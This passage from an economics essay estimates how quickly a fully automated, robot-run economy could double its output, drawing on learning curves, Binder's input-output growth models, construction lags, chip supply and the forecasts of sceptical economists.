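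| 3 | 4.2 years | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 17 hours |

The bottom row is not believable, since nobody could ship materials and build a factory in 17 hours. The middle rows are plausible if builders also learn to work much faster. Even slow learning saves about two years.

Learning will probably be uneven, though. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that Earth's energy could support 10^14 humanoids, a billion times the number made so far. That is 30 doublings, and extending the learning curves that far cuts the doubling time to a few days at the slow end and less than a second at the fast end. But industry as a whole has only about nine doublings left. Steelmaking and construction are already huge, so they have far fewer doublings left than robots do in which to get cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any equipment with a poor learning curve could hold back everything else, and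 they take days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time, based on how quickly animals multiply.

Jones and Tonetti reach a similar conclusion about automation in general. In their model, tasks depend on one another, so the slowest-improving ones limit total output. When they halt further automation, productivity growth falls dramatically, even though machines keep improving rapidly at the tasks they already do.

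The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises a different objection. Steady exponential growth requires that doubling capital exactly doubles output, and if output rises even slightly less, growth eventually slows. This is correct, but the slowdown can take a long time to matter. If output rises with capital to the power 0.95 instead of 1, nine doublings of capital reduce the growth rate by about a quarter, lengthening a 12-month doubling time to 16 months. Over the same nine doublings, learning at the rate of the wider economy would raise the growth rate eightfold.

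### Would superintelligent AI learn faster?

These learning curves come from industries run by humans. AI far more capable than any human might learn more from each robot it built, and people disagree about how that would change the curve.

One view is that if AI learned more from each robot built, costs would make a single extra drop. Learning ten times as much per robot would put it as far along the curve as if ten times as many robots had been built, which is 3.3 doublings ahead. Costs would be a bit less than half what they would otherwise have been, and would then fall at the same rate per doubling as before. The opposing view is that the curve would be steeper, so that cost might halve every two doublings instead of every three.

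The main argument against a steeper curve is that AI's advantage would have to keep growing. After nine doublings, people would need to build 23 times as many robots as the AI to reach the same cost, and after 30 doublings, 33,000 times as many. The reply is that human learning may stall where AI's would not. Engineers who understand forces and materials can design a rope bridge that holds at the first attempt, while builders who rely on trial and error might fail many times first or never succeed.

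A 23-fold advantage doesn't seem absurd, so this objection is weak over the nine doublings that matter most here. But the single jump at the start would save more time than a steeper curve. If the first doubling takes one year, a steeper curve shortens nine doublings from 4.2 years to 3.3, while a tenfold jump shortens them to 2.0. The one-year estimate may already include some of that jump, because it includes a gain from better AI management.

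### Dollars and physical quantities

All of these payback times use dollars to stand in for tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours and hours of machining, but prices can move quite differently from physical output. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Facts About Manufacturing* reports that value added by American makers of nondurable goods rose 8% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but fell 1% after adjusting for inflation. A payback calculation using the unadjusted figures would suggest that these factories had become better at copying themselves, even though they had produced slightly less.

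Full automation would change prices far more. The $240,000 that a robot earns in a year is based on human wages, and competition between robots would push those earnings down. Todd expects a robot eventually to cost less than $1 an hour to run. If robot work sold for only $1 an hour, each robot would earn at most $8,760 a year, and a $10,000 robot would take 14 months to pay for itself instead of 15 days, even though it did the same amount of work. Binder therefore measures growth in physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP.

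This problem affects the factory estimate less. If machinery prices halved, a machinery maker's equipment and output would both lose about half their value, so the ratio between them would stay about the same. A robot's price and a worker's wage aren't linked in this way. But the changes cancel out only for factories that make the kind of equipment they use, and a single figure for all of manufacturing also includes businesses that don't, such as breweries and drug companies.

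## Maximum growth rates calculated from input-output tables

Economists can use input-output tables to separate industries that help produce more machines, such as machine-tool making, from those that don't, such as brewing. They can trace a lathe to the steel it is made of, the steel to the furnace that produced it, and the furnace to the power station that supplies it, and then calculate the maximum growth rate of the whole network of industries.

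According to Binder, Leontief used his input-output tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. This suggests that the inputs needed to make ordinary industrial goods can stay fairly stable for several years, though forecasting an economy that doubles every year is harder.

### How the calculation works

The calculation needs three grids of numbers, each with a row for every good and a column for every industry. Grid A gives the amount of each good that an industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the electricity used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. Grid B gives the plant and equipment the industry must own to produce a dollar of output a year. Grid D gives the equipment it must buy each year to replace what has worn out.

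Write x for the list of every industry's yearly output. If all of it goes back into production, then

x = Ax + Dx + λBx

The first term on the right is materials and energy, the second is replacements, and the third is new plant. The third term comes from the capital requirement, which Watkins writes as K = BX in *Dynamic Input-Output Analysis*. For output to grow at rate λ, the capital stock must grow at the same rate, so industry must add λ times the existing stock each year.

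The unknowns are λ and the proportions between the outputs in x. If λ is too high, some good will fall short whatever the proportions, and if it is too low, some output that could have gone into faster growth will be left over. The maximum growth rate is the highest λ at which the equation balances without any industry's output being negative. Mathematicians call this a generalised eigenvalue problem, and a computer can solve it for hundreds of industries. In the solution, the breweries' output is zero because beer isn't needed to make machines.

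An economy with only two industries is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that making one unit of machines a year takes 1 unit of machinery and 0.1 unit of power, that making one unit of power a year takes 5 units of machinery, and that 5% of all machinery wears out each year. For every unit of yearly machine output, the economy then needs

1 (in the machine factories) + 0.1 × 5 (in the power stations) = 1.5 units of machinery

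The one unit of new machines has to cover both wear and growth, so

1 = (λ + 0.05) × 1.5
λ = 1 / 1.5 − 0.05 = 0.62 a year

This economy doubles in 1.1 years. If power needed 10 units of machinery instead of 5, the total would be 2 units, λ would fall to 0.45 and the doubling time would rise to 1.5 years.

The machine factory is the same in both cases. Its owner would calculate a payback time of one year in each, which after allowing for wear suggests a growth rate of 0.95 per year and a doubling time of nine months. This calculation leaves out the machinery that has to go into power stations.

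Prices also distort the result less than they do in a payback calculation. If the price of power doubles, producing a dollar's worth of power takes half as much machinery, but each machine needs twice as many dollars' worth of power. The two changes cancel, so λ stays at 0.62. They don't cancel when a single industry in the table makes several products whose prices change by different proportions, so dividing the economy as finely as possible helps.

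### The American economy with robot workers

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder fills in the three grids for 398 American industries. The data on materials and energy come from the 2017 input-output tables. The value of each industry's plant and equipment comes from official capital accounts, which divide it into about 60 types, such as trucks, metalworking machines and warehouses. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings 2–4%, and Binder applies these rates industry by industry. Private industry also depends on public roads, water systems and power companies, so Binder includes their capital too, which raises the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

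The calculation also depends on how many hours a week plants are assumed to run. If a factory doubles its hours, it needs half as much equipment for each unit of yearly output. Binder uses Census Bureau surveys in which manufacturers estimate how much they could produce under different conditions, and compares four levels of plant use. The lowest is the current level. Full production means no machines sit idle during existing shifts. Emergency utilisation means running round the clock, as in a war, with normal stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The highest level allows no stops.

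| How hard plants run | λ if labour is free | λ with robot and computing costs | λ if those costs are ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 (doubles in 1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

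The most useful single figure is 0.79 a year, for emergency utilisation with the expected costs of robots and computing. Binder thinks an automated economy would reach somewhat higher utilisation than that, since robots could change tools and make repairs faster than human crews. It would still have to stop at times to replace worn cutting tools and maintain furnaces. The bottom row is also optimistic for construction, where the working week now averages 40 hours out of 168. Machines that run longer may also wear out sooner. If wear rose in proportion to output, the emergency rates would be about 0.025 lower and the bottom-row rates about 0.09 lower.

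To replace the workers, Binder adds two industries to the table, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. A $30,000 robot working round the clock does the work of about four people who each cost $70,000 a year, so replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes about 10 cents of spending on robots. Replacing any worker, manual or not, also takes computing. Binder uses Carlsmith's (2020) estimate that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times that. Since people work fewer than a quarter of the hours in a year, one server can replace about 130 of them. Including its share of the building, cooling and networks, the server costs about $425,000, or 5 cents for each dollar of yearly wages it replaces.

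The total is 15 cents of capital per dollar of wages, compared with the $5 that manufacturers already hold, so the expected costs lower λ only from 0.85 to 0.79.

In the table from Part 1, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts λ from 0.79 to 0.46, which would add nearly six years to the nine doublings from 20 TW to 10 PW. Binder, however, wrote in an August 2026 article that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. At $1.50 per dollar of wages, robots and computing would add 30% to a manufacturer's capital, and probably more to a builder's, since construction uses a lot of labour and fairly little equipment. Carlsmith's range for the computing power needed to match the brain covers four orders of magnitude, so the requirement could be much more than ten times the central estimate, or much less.

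An economy growing at the maximum rate would have a very different mix of output from today's. Construction would rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1% and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots would be only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Shifting to this mix takes years, and the maximum rate doesn't indicate how many.

### Other countries and other economists

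Maximum growth rates are similar in other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them, using coarser tables with 45 industries and assuming that plants run as they do now. Ireland and the United Kingdom came out implausibly high because of problems in their data. The other 16 ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, which correspond to doubling times of 1.8 and 1.0 years. Their average was 0.54, the same as the American figure. The detailed American tables give 0.61, so the coarser tables may slightly understate growth in other countries too.

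Separate research on profit rates gives a slower maximum growth rate. Economists have long calculated the highest profit rate an economy could earn if it paid no wages, using essentially the same equation as for maximum growth. Ochoa (1989), in *Values, prices, and wage-profit curves in the US economy*, set up this equation for 71 American industries between 1947 and 1972. Tsoulfidis (2022), in *Capital Theory Debates*, did the same with the 2012 American table and found that the economy needs 3.02 units of capital for each unit of yearly output. Its maximum growth rate is therefore 1 / 3.02 = 0.33 a year, a doubling time of 2.1 years.

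That is little more than half of Binder's 0.61 for free labour at current utilisation. Part of the gap comes from taxes, which Tsoulfidis counts as a cost of production. Tsoulfidis also gives every industry the same mix of capital goods, so a steelworks and a law firm expand by buying buildings, vehicles and computers in the same proportions. Binder's industry-by-industry mix is more realistic, and taxes are not a physical input to growth as steel is. But the gap shows that two competent calculations from the same country's accounts can differ by almost a factor of two. If plants ran at emergency levels and Tsoulfidis's figure rose in the same proportion as Binder's, it would be about 0.46, a doubling time of a year and a half.

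The profit literature also helps explain why no real economy has come near these rates. *A Geometric Approach to the Transformation Problem of Values* (2026) proves that if workers need a minimum standard of living, profits have a ceiling below the technical maximum, because higher profits would leave wages too low to cover that minimum. Robots need upkeep too, but at Binder's prices the equipment to replace a worker costs less than two months' wages.

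### Waiting for factories to open

The calculation so far assumes that a new factory starts producing as soon as its parts are made. In reality, construction takes time, and the delay substantially slows a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubles every ten months, capital that spends two years under construction produces nothing for more than two doublings.

To see how much this matters, take an economy with a single kind of capital, K, that would grow at rate r with no lag. If everything it makes takes L years to enter service, then the capital it adds today depends on how much it had L years ago:

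dK/dt = r × K(t − L)

If K grows steadily at rate λ, then L years ago it was smaller by a factor of e^(−λL). Putting that into the equation gives

λ = r × e^(−λL)

λ appears on both sides of the equation, so the easiest way to solve for it is to guess a value, calculate the right-hand side, and repeat until the two sides agree. With r = 0.8, a three-month lag gives λ = 0.68 and a two-year lag gives 0.38.

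The table compares this formula with Binder's full model at emergency utilisation. The full model starts from 0.79, and this version of it applies delays only to buildings and other structures.

| Lag | λ if all capital waits (formula, r = 0.8) | Doubling time | λ if only structures wait (Binder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 0.79 |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 12 months | 0.73 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.68 |
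| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months | 0.60 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months | 0.49 |

Structures are roughly half of the capital, so delaying them alone lowers the growth rate about half as much as delaying all of it. When Binder delays both structures and equipment by three months, the result is 0.66, very close to the formula's answer. The simple formula is therefore a reasonable way to judge other cases.

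Lags also reduce the gains from better methods. If r doubled from 0.8 to 1.6, an economy with a three-month lag would grow 76% faster, but one with a two-year lag would grow only 44% faster. In this formula, shortening the lag by 1% raises growth more than making capital 1% cheaper does, but only if the lag is longer than about 1.4 doubling times.

The relevant lag is the average time materials wait on site, which is about half the construction time because builders bring them in throughout the job. Most factories take a year or two to build, so the average wait is six to twelve months. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish construction in three to six months. That is about as fast as people build the quickest large plants today, so it is believable for an ordinary factory but less believable for every dam, refinery and chip plant.

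Binder's summary figures are based on more cautious lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. With those lags and an allowance for costlier raw materials and energy, λ is 0.59 at emergency utilisation and 0.95 if plants run continuously. Doubling then takes between nine and fourteen months.

These growth rates assume that people consume nothing. Binder uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consumption now against having more later. This lowers the growth rates from 0.59 and 0.95 a year to 0.32 and 0.57, giving doubling times of 2.2 and 1.2 years. Competition could push investment higher. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have over twice the industry of the second after two years. Whether governments and owners would reinvest this much is a guess about politics,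 and it affects the doubling time about as much as anything in the tables.

### Methods designed for robots

Every figure so far assumes the production methods of 2017, when labour was expensive and capital was cheap to borrow. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap and capital expensive. In Part 3 of the series, Binder estimates that such an economy could grow faster by switching to other existing or past methods, at a maximum rate of between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

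The starting point differs slightly from Part 1's. Binder gives each industry its own lags, assuming that AI removes all the time spent on permits and paperwork and that builders match the fastest projects on record. At emergency utilisation, with robot and computing costs included but no allowance for costlier raw materials, λ is 0.68. Four changes to the methods then raise λ.

The best-supported change is to remove everything industry needs only because people work in it, such as payroll departments, canteens and head offices. Binder went through the table row by row, cutting some items completely, such as offices, and taking 10% off the cost of others, such as factory buildings and trucks, which could do without locker rooms and driver's cabs. This raises λ from 0.68 to 0.88. Some of the cuts are crude, particularly those to legal and accounting services, since an automated firm would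 still need contracts and audits. But most of the saving comes from removing offices, which is simple to justify.

Better management adds less, because Binder assumes that half of the gain would consist of saving labour, which robots have already made cheap.

Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner could help more. Suppose a machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, while a flimsier one costs $80, does the same work and lasts 15. If money earns 5% a year, the durable machine costs about $8.30 a year in lost interest and wear, and the flimsy one $9.30. If building more factories returns 80% a year, the costs are $83 and $69, because lost interest then matters much more than how long the machine lasts.

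The principle is sound, but nobody has measured how far engineers could apply it. Binder's upper limits for each kind of equipment are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on test data. Reaching these limits would raise λ from 0.68 to nearly 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from lighter or shorter-lived buildings. Many parts can't be changed much, because a foundation has to carry its load and a cable its current however long they need to last.

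The fourth change is to use more labour and less machinery. Robots and computing would cost about 8% of current wages, so ten robots with simple tools could be cheaper than one with an elaborate machine. Economists have measured how firms respond to small wage differences, and Binder has to extrapolate from those results to a fall of more than 90%. In the model, half of all industries more than halve their machinery per unit of output, which is a very large change to infer from such evidence. All four changes together bring λ to 1.28, or 1.41 with the most optimistic limits on equipment.

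### Borrowing from 1947

American input-output tables, which go back to 1947, provide another way to estimate the effect of cheap labour. Over the seven decades since then, the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved. Companies kept replacing workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital needed to produce each tonne of steel. If robots did the work, some of the older methods, which need less capital, would be the better choice again.

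Binder treats the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands that can trade with one another. Each island has to use the methods of its own year, and only the 2017 island can make robots and chips. A computer then finds the cheapest source for each tradable good. Only 97 of the 398 goods are tradable, aluminium among them, because many products, such as office buildings, have changed too much between 1947 and 2017.

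| Methods | λ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, fast construction | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Also without anything that exists only for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with older methods for goods measured in physical units | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, with better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 5 months |

The third row is the fastest result with solid support. It compares tonnes with tonnes and kilowatt-hours with kilowatt-hours, and real factories once used all of its methods. The bottom row also includes the untested limits on equipment and compares some goods by their inflation-adjusted value, which is risky for machinery that has changed a lot since 1987.

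Even the third row may be flawed, because Binder has no survey of how hard plants could run in 1947 and the model applies the 2017 figures to every year. If mills already worked longer hours in 1947 than in 2017, part of their apparent advantage came from those hours, and the model counts that part twice.

At such high rates, slow processes in small industries begin to matter. Binder allows 90 days for timber, enough to cut and mill trees that are already standing. Assuming a full-year biological cycle instead changes the results for older methods by 0.15 to 0.45. Builders could presumably use less wood, but timber has a surprisingly large effect for an economy of steel and machine tools, which is a reason to distrust the second digit of any of these rates. Binder also did not recalculate the effect of scarcer ores and fuels for the new methods.

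A λ of about 0.9 to 1.1 is therefore a fair estimate for existing methods adapted to robots, before allowing for consumption or scarcer resources. The upper half of Binder's range of 1 to 2 is possible but depends on engineering that nobody has tried.

### Are advanced chips a hidden bottleneck?

The most common specific objection concerns chips. An automated economy needs them for all its computing, and very few companies make up the supply chain for the most advanced ones. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026) reports that the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, ships about 50 a year at $350 million each. It also reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes 90% of the most advanced chips, and that each new plant needs 12 to 18 months of engineering before most of its chips work. If demand for ASML's machines grew in proportion to the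 economy, the company would have to ship about 25,600 a year after nine doublings.

Critics of Binder's estimate doubt that money alone can expand such a complicated industry so quickly. The problem might not appear until the fourth doubling, because in the first, chipmakers could still take capacity from other products. This objection is a specific case of the weak-link argument that Jones and Tonetti make about automation in general.

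Binder's tables could hide a problem like this. Their materials data list semiconductors separately, but their capital data cover only about 70 broad groups, and each of the 398 industries is given its group's average. The tables therefore treat a chip plant full of ASML's machines as needing the same capital per dollar of output as other businesses in its group, which probably include firms that assemble computers.

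Replying to a reader under the username djbinder, Binder argued that chips are too small a share of capital to hold back growth, even if they cost far more than expected, and that industry can make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. Binder also distinguished expanding today's chip industry from running an economy that already has the right mix of plants. Part 1 is meant to describe only the second. But Binder admitted to not having looked into chips in detail and said that a larger sector could contain a hidden bottleneck.

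A rough calculation can test the reply. Replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes 5 cents of data centre, of which about half, 2.5 cents, is chips. Suppose the economy grows at 0.79 a year and replaces a quarter of its chips annually. It then has to buy

2.5 × (0.79 + 0.25) = 2.6 cents of chips a year

Suppose, pessimistically, that chip plants need $5 of capital for every dollar of chips they make in a year. That comes to 13 cents of chip plant per dollar of wages, less than 3% of the $5 of capital that manufacturers hold, so Binder is right if we consider only cost.

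Delay makes the problem worse. If a chip plant takes two years to build, its parts sit unused for about a year on average, and another year and a half of engineering brings the wait to 2.5 years. An economy growing at 0.79 per year would have to start e^(0.79 × 2.5) = 7.2 times as much chip plant as it would without the delay. That raises the 13 cents to 94, nearly a fifth of the $5. Building extra plants does make up for the delay, as Binder says, but the added cost would slow growth noticeably, though it wouldn't come close to stopping it. Part 3 does include a start-up delay for chips and 90 days to process each wafer, but its headline results assume that AI can cut such delays to about a third.

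The reply is weakest if AI needs far more computing than a brain. At 100 times the central estimate, the same calculation gives $13 of chip plant per dollar of wages even with no delay, more than twice the value of everything else the manufacturer owns. Chips would then be the main limit on growth. Binder accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth substantially, but expects the slowdown to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

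Chip supply is already tight. In a survey by IBM and the industry association SEMI, 83% of AI chip buyers reported supply problems. There may be some slack elsewhere, since the consultancy Deloitte notes that AI chips are high in value but use only a small part of the world's chipmaking capacity. But much of the remaining capacity makes older kinds of chips, which are good enough for motor controllers but much less useful for running large AI models. Converting the suitable plants would give a one-time boost early on, and after that chipmakers would have to grow as fast as other industries.

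## How long the changeover from today's economy would take

Even if a fully automated economy can double every year, output would not double in the first year. Growing that fast requires already making machines, metals and buildings in the right proportions, but today's economy mostly makes things for people to consume. Machine-tool makers, steelworks and power companies would have to expand before the rest of industry could grow at full speed.

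A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose investors put a share f of each year's output, Y, into a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The sector's capital, K, starts at zero and grows by

dK/dt = λK + fY

which gives

K = (fY / λ) × (e^(λt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If a dollar of yearly output takes c dollars of capital, that happens after

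t = ln(1 + λc / f) / λ

The United States now invests about 13% of its output in buildings, equipment and housing. If all of that went to the automated sector, with λ = 0.6 and c = 3, output would double in 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1% of output, doubling would take 12.5 years. Investing 130 times less makes doubling take less than three times as long, because the new sector's growth comes mostly from its own output.

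### A planner for 71 industries

Binder has modelled the changeover in more detail, using the 2017 American tables simplified to 71 industries. In the model, a planner takes over the economy on the day full automation arrives and decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new plant to build. No industry can produce more than its plant allows. New plant has to be built from what is left after replacing worn-out equipment and giving consumers at least as much as they get today. Imports and exports stay as they are.

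The quickest way to produce a lot of almost any product, whether electricity or shoes, is to build up machinery, metals and construction first and switch to that product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem because a driver on a long trip saves time by going to the motorway first, even if it is out of the way.

Industries grow at very different speeds during the changeover. The machinery and metals industries double within months, because they are small and the planner can redirect labour and materials to them from other industries. Utilities, which supply electricity and gas, are the slowest of the industries that growth depends on. They are already a large part of the economy, so there are fewer spare resources to redirect to them, and power plants need a lot of capital for each unit of output. Since every other industry needs energy, Binder treats utilities as the best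 single measure of the economy's size.

| Assumptions | Utilities double after | Quadruple after | Reach 8 times after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as now | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computing at expected cost, plants run as now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| The same costs, emergency utilisation | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

In the bottom row, the first three doublings take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. The maximum growth rate in these simplified tables is 0.71 a year, which doubles the economy in just under a year, so by the third doubling the economy has nearly the right mix. Paying for robots and computing adds only a few months, while running plants harder saves about two years. That saving is less certain for power than for factories, because solar panels and wind turbines already run whenever the weather allows. Running plants harder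 would increase power mainly by speeding up the factories that make the panels and turbines.

### Construction, saving and scrap

These results assume that new plant starts working immediately. With the lags Binder uses for the maximum growth rate, the first doubling takes about four years instead of 2.4. The planner also reinvests an implausible share of output, over 60% by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. The next table limits that share and applies the same lag to everything. All its figures are for emergency utilisation.

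| Most that the economy can invest | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% of output | 2.4 years, then 1.4 | 4.1 years, then 1.9 | 5.6 years, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6 years, then 1.9 | 4.3 years, then 2.3 | 5.8 years, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 years, then 2.8 | 5.3 years, then 3.2 | 6.7 years, then over 3.3 |

The middle case is a sensible central estimate, with the first doubling taking 4.3 years and the second 2.3. Saving more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the limit is then how fast the machine-building industries can expand.

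Investing half of output would be unusual but not far beyond precedent. Erdil and Besiroglu note that some East Asian countries have saved about 40%. It would also be easier than it sounds, because nobody in the model consumes less than they do now. In Binder's results, people in an economy that saves 60–80% consume more within a few years than they would have at a lower saving rate.

Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would eventually double every 20 months. Two doublings would take 3.3 years at that pace, but the first two take 6.6 years in the central case, so starting with the wrong mix of industries adds about three years.

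Scrapping things the new economy doesn't need would save very little time. Americans own about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals. Binder let the planner demolish some of this and reuse the parts, and the first doubling came at most a few months sooner, even when the parts were unrealistically easy to recover. People are using most of these buildings and equipment, and a house contains little that would help to build a power station. Postponing purchases of cars and other durable goods doesn't help much either, because they are less than 2% of consumption.

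The model requires over 20 million robots by about the fourth year. If Denain and Rivière's ambitious forecast for humanoids held and growth continued for another year, makers would have built roughly 20 million humanoids by four years after a demand shock. Under the forecast they consider clearly achievable, the total would be closer to 6 million. Simpler robots could do some of the work, but the model's growth in the early years is still somewhat fast.

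Some of its other simplifications make the changeover look too quick. The planner knows that full automation will last, never builds the wrong factory and starts on the first day. Real investors might hesitate, and robot builders would need practice before they could finish a plant in six months. But the economy will probably have shifted towards machinery before full automation arrives. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that investment in data centres has risen sharply, as have prices for inputs such as memory chips. Binder expects a similar shift on a much larger scale. Investors would bid up the price of machinery and construction work, idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted.

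### Why many economists expect much less

Most economists who have published estimates expect AI to add far less to growth. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53%. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu expects AI to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years, so a gain of 0.66% implies an average saving of about 13%. The lower figure allows for harder tasks, where success depends on context and is difficult to measure. With extra investment included, Acemoglu expects AI to raise GDP by 1.1–1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

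The result depends heavily on the formula's inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares it with a forecast by Aghion and Bunel, who use the same method with different inputs. They expect AI to raise productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu's paper dismisses, without good evidence, the gains from improving tasks that machines already do.

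Neither forecast is about full automation. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that really large productivity gains would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which could do the mental work that people do). Binder's model assumes AI of that kind from the start. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore evidence about how soon the changeover might start, but it is little help in estimating how long the changeover would last.

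In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. At that rate GDP doubles in 14 to 18 years. Their forecast is harder to dismiss because they expect AI's abilities to keep improving very fast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, presents three scenarios, and growth exceeds 10% a year only in the extreme one. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year, which would double it in five years.

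These forecasts can be compatible with Binder's. Doubling in 4.3 years requires average growth of 17% a year, but those 4.3 years begin only at full automation. If that came in 2040, Moll and Imas could be right about nearly all of their 15 years and Binder could be right about the 2040s. These forecasts are also for GDP, which can rise slowly while the output of steel and electricity grows fast, if those goods become cheap and people spend most of their money on other things.

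### Tasks that machines cannot do

The main theoretical reason to expect slow growth is the weak-link argument, which Jones and Tonetti illustrate by calculating what would happen if AI did all cognitive work with unlimited productivity. They assume that this work accounts for a third of GDP and that doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing less of another. They measure the second assumption with a number, σ, which they set at 0.3. Output then rises by a factor of

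(1 / (1 − 1/3))^(0.3/0.7) = 1.19

That is a gain of 19%, once. Physical work, which nobody has automated in this example, holds back everything else.

Jones and Tonetti also model automation spreading over time. If it continues as it has since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every kind of machine improves as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and explodes before 2060, but only if people no longer do any essential task.

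The historical record so far supports those who expect a slow changeover. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, cars, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but its user's productivity has not risen in proportion.

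Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of those inventions allowed investors to make more workers. This difference explains why past technologies may be a poor guide to full automation, but the argument doesn't apply if automation stops slightly short of that.

If people stay in their present jobs and machines take over 95% of tasks, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output. Erdil and Besiroglu assume almost the same σ, one third, but let people move from automated jobs to the remaining tasks. The figures in the last column are calculated on the assumption that power use rises in proportion to output.

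| Tasks that only humans can do | Largest rise in output | Power use |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89-fold | 1.8 PW |
| 10% | 32-fold | 0.6 PW |
| 25% | 8-fold | 0.16 PW |

These are upper limits, since they assume machines can do unlimited amounts of the work that people don't. If people still had to do a quarter of tasks, industry would run short of workers after three doublings, when it was still far below any plausible limit on what Earth can hold. If people had to do only 5% of tasks, industry could double six or seven times before running short.

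Several recent papers propose tasks that might still need people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that machines can never do some essential physical task, and shows that human labour would then persist even with unlimited computing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that the last bottleneck will be checking the machines' work, even if AI does 99% of all work. If workers from every other job could help with the checking, output could still rise at least a hundredfold. But many of them couldn't. A former lorry driver, for example, would need years of training before approving the design of a chip plant.

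Industry needs a narrower set of tasks than the whole economy does. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people may keep doing for decades, including nursing a patient with dementia, teaching a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that people can keep doing tasks such as dementia nursing and professional sport without slowing an industrial expansion. Rewiring is a better example of a bottleneck, but builders could design new factories so that robots can install the cables.

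The same post attributes almost all of the disagreement to when general-purpose robots will become as capable as a typical worker. It predicts around 2030, while Jones's numbers imply the 2040s or later. The post's evidence is mostly the rapid progress of AI on computer tasks, which is weak support for a forecast about robots' physical abilities.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the economists' model spreads new ideas across all tasks, although companies would have strong reasons to aim research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also has no separate category for digital workers, whose number investors could increase. Adding either targeted research or digital workers would speed up growth in the model, but Coey has not built a version with them, so nobody knows by how much.

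If AI removes the need for human thought, the next limit is physical capital, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). Economists and Binder agree on this, and the input-output tables measure how quickly industry could make more physical capital.

### Who would buy it all

Factories could also stop multiplying if nobody wanted more goods. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That answers the objection for the first few years, but a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, and Earth's limit may be nine doublings away. It also depends on people being able to pay for these goods after losing their wages.

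People may prefer human teachers, therapists or athletes even when machines are better. Erdil and Besiroglu think this preference applies to 5–10% of current tasks and is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They add that growth in military strength or chip production could be explosive even if GDP growth were not. AI systems that owned property might also buy things for their own purposes.

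Much of the demand beyond the first few doublings would therefore have to come from governments, the owners of machines or the machines themselves. Their uses for 500 times today's industry are harder to predict than a poor household's use for a better house.

### Permits, slow adoption and rival states

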